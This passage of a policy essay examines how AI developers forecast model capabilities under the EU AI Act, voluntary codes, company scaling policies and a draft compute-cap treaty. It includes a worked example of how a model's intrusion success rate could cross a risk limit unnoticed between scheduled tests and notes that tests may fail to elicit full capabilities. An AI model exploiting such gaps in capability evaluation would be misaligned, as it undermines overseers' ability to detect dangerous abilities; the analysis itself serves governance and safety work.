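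The first prediction required is of training compute, which a developer can predict accurately because it plans and pays for the run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has to notify the Commission at that point and report the figure and how it calculated it. If the estimate is below, the developer has to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life.

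The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The European Commission asks for whatever the developer knows about the model's capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A developer can therefore submit a forecast from small models as evidence before training. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe relevant details such as the model's design, data, training techniques and expected tools.

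The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments have to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is harder the further a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission takes the excess into account. Safeguards don't count as grounds for an exception. The rule therefore separates what a model can do from what it will do, which ControlAI's documents don't clearly distinguish.

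But the Commission doesn't say how good a forecast must be. It doesn't ask for an upper prediction limit, a record of past forecasts, or the same elicitation for the small models as for the large one. A developer could submit a single best estimate and meet the formal requirements, although the Commission could still find it unconvincing.

The Commission compares the planned model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. This is stricter for a developer that notifies before training, because the leading models are likely to improve before training ends. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model that takes six months to train and finishes 7 points behind the leading model would equal the best model from the day of notification. Its developer would therefore have to forecast a gap of more than 7 points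 at the end of training.

The comparison also doesn't measure danger. If every leading model could break into defended networks, a model well behind them might also be able to, and could still qualify as an exception. The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on other criteria, even after accepting the developer's arguments.

A wrong forecast has limited consequences, because arguing from it doesn't suspend any of the developer's duties. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and end only when the developer learns that the Commission has accepted the argument. The developer then has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it gave proves to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A benchmark score far above the forecast would presumably require a new notification.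 The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify it at all.

A developer may have only one chance to make its case. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer submits its arguments with the notification, and it can request a reassessment after six months only if the Commission classified the model on its own initiative. A developer that notifies before training therefore has to rely on a forecast, even though scores measured a few months later would be more convincing.

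I think this is still the better of the two legal designs.

A developer in California could have skipped the precautions based on its own forecast, while a European developer has to follow the rules until the Commission accepts its forecast.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice, and enforcement in 2026

Developers can show that they comply with the European duties by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary. Under its safety chapter, they define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They must also leave a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities that their tests failed to bring out. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at points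 defined by time, compute or stage of development.

Companies use these forecasts to see when they are approaching a tier, so that they can prepare. The forecasts don't exempt a model from any requirements, so companies have less reason to make them too low.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) reports that the requests about safety covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models, but it doesn't mention capability forecasts.

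More developers will probably have a reason to use the exception. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Many of those models will be well behind the leaders, so their developers can make the kind of claim that forecasts support best.

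### Company policies that replace long forecasts with frequent tests

The three leading American developers have each published a policy on dangerous capabilities. The table lists the early versions that set numerical testing intervals. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods.

| Policy | When new tests are due | Forecast | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023) | After a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major advance in methods | Whether a model will reach a given risk level | Tests on a version tailored to the dangerous task |
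| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) | After a sixfold increase, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | None required | Early-warning tests, meant to trigger before the critical level |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) | After a fourfold increase, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation | An informal one, of whether results will improve before the next round | The model has to be well below the threshold |

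In the invented intrusion exercises, the interval between tests affects how far the success rate can rise unnoticed. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a loss of 1.80, and a test at 10²⁶ FLOP finds a success rate of 9%. Just before the next test, the rate would be about 14% with a twofold interval, 19% with a fourfold one and 22% with a sixfold one. If the limit is 20%, the model could cross it unnoticed only with the sixfold interval, but the fourfold one leaves only about one percentage point for better elicitation. A company therefore has to choose its margin and interval together, and a reviewer can check the margin only if the company states it as a number.

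None of these policies requires a company to show, before it starts a run, that the model will stay below a limit. OpenAI's 2023 framework comes closest. It commits OpenAI to the following rule. If a model reaches the "critical" risk level, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, OpenAI will have sufficient safeguards ready by the time the model gets there. A forecast triggers precautions under this framework, whereas it would have removed them under California's bill. The difference matters most when a company makes no forecast, because it could then carry on as before under OpenAI's rule but would have had to take every precaution under California's.

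All three companies have since revised their policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's, in force since February 2026, is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Unlike a law, a company's own policy can be weakened by the company when a forecast becomes inconvenient.

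### When a company cannot rule a capability out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

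Anthropic had followed the same principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model needed them. Such a rule has a large practical advantage over predicting that a model will stay below a limit, because the company doesn't need an accurate forecast. Its uncertainty is enough to trigger the precautions.

However, OpenAI's statement is weak evidence that the company can predict capabilities. "Cannot rule out" would have been just as true if Astra had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also made the statement when it already had a version of Astra to work with. If OpenAI had needed to claim that Astra would stay below a stated limit before starting the training run, the same admission at that point would have prevented the run.

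### Capping compute instead

Another approach is to limit the training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training with more than 10²³. Countries would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and track large groups of AI chips to detect hidden runs.

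Inspectors can check compliance with a compute cap much more easily than they can check a capability forecast. A developer knows its planned compute before the run, and an inspector can compare that figure with the chips and time used. Neither has to fit a curve or argue about whether testing brought out the model's full capabilities. The separate cap on post-training also limits capability gains that a cap on pretraining alone would not cover.

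A cap still depends on a prediction that no model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP will be dangerous, but the treaty's drafters make that prediction for every developer. Their evidence is better than a frontier developer's, because companies have already trained models with that much compute and people have used and tested them for years. The prediction has to cover better methods, but not larger models.

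Those methods weaken the cap over time, because compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. In the same invented example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need a gain equivalent to about 470 times as much compute to reach a 20% success rate. That would take about 5.6 years if methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, or about 2.7 years at a factor of 10. To slow this, the draft treaty would also restrict research into better methods and let officials lower the thresholds. The research restriction would be harder to enforce than a limit checked by counting chips, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

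The thresholds can also loosen over time if they depend on price. The later versions of California's bill covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million. thezvi pointed out that as chips got cheaper, developers could use more compute without being covered.

A cap also prohibits large models that are plainly harmless. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to predict the weather, which falls outside the European rules for general-purpose models because it isn't one. The draft treaty would let officials make exceptions for fields they consider safe, such as medical technology, but they would have to judge in advance what the system will be unable to do. They could do this for the cancer-scan network by inspecting its design, but for a general model trained on text they would need a capability forecast.
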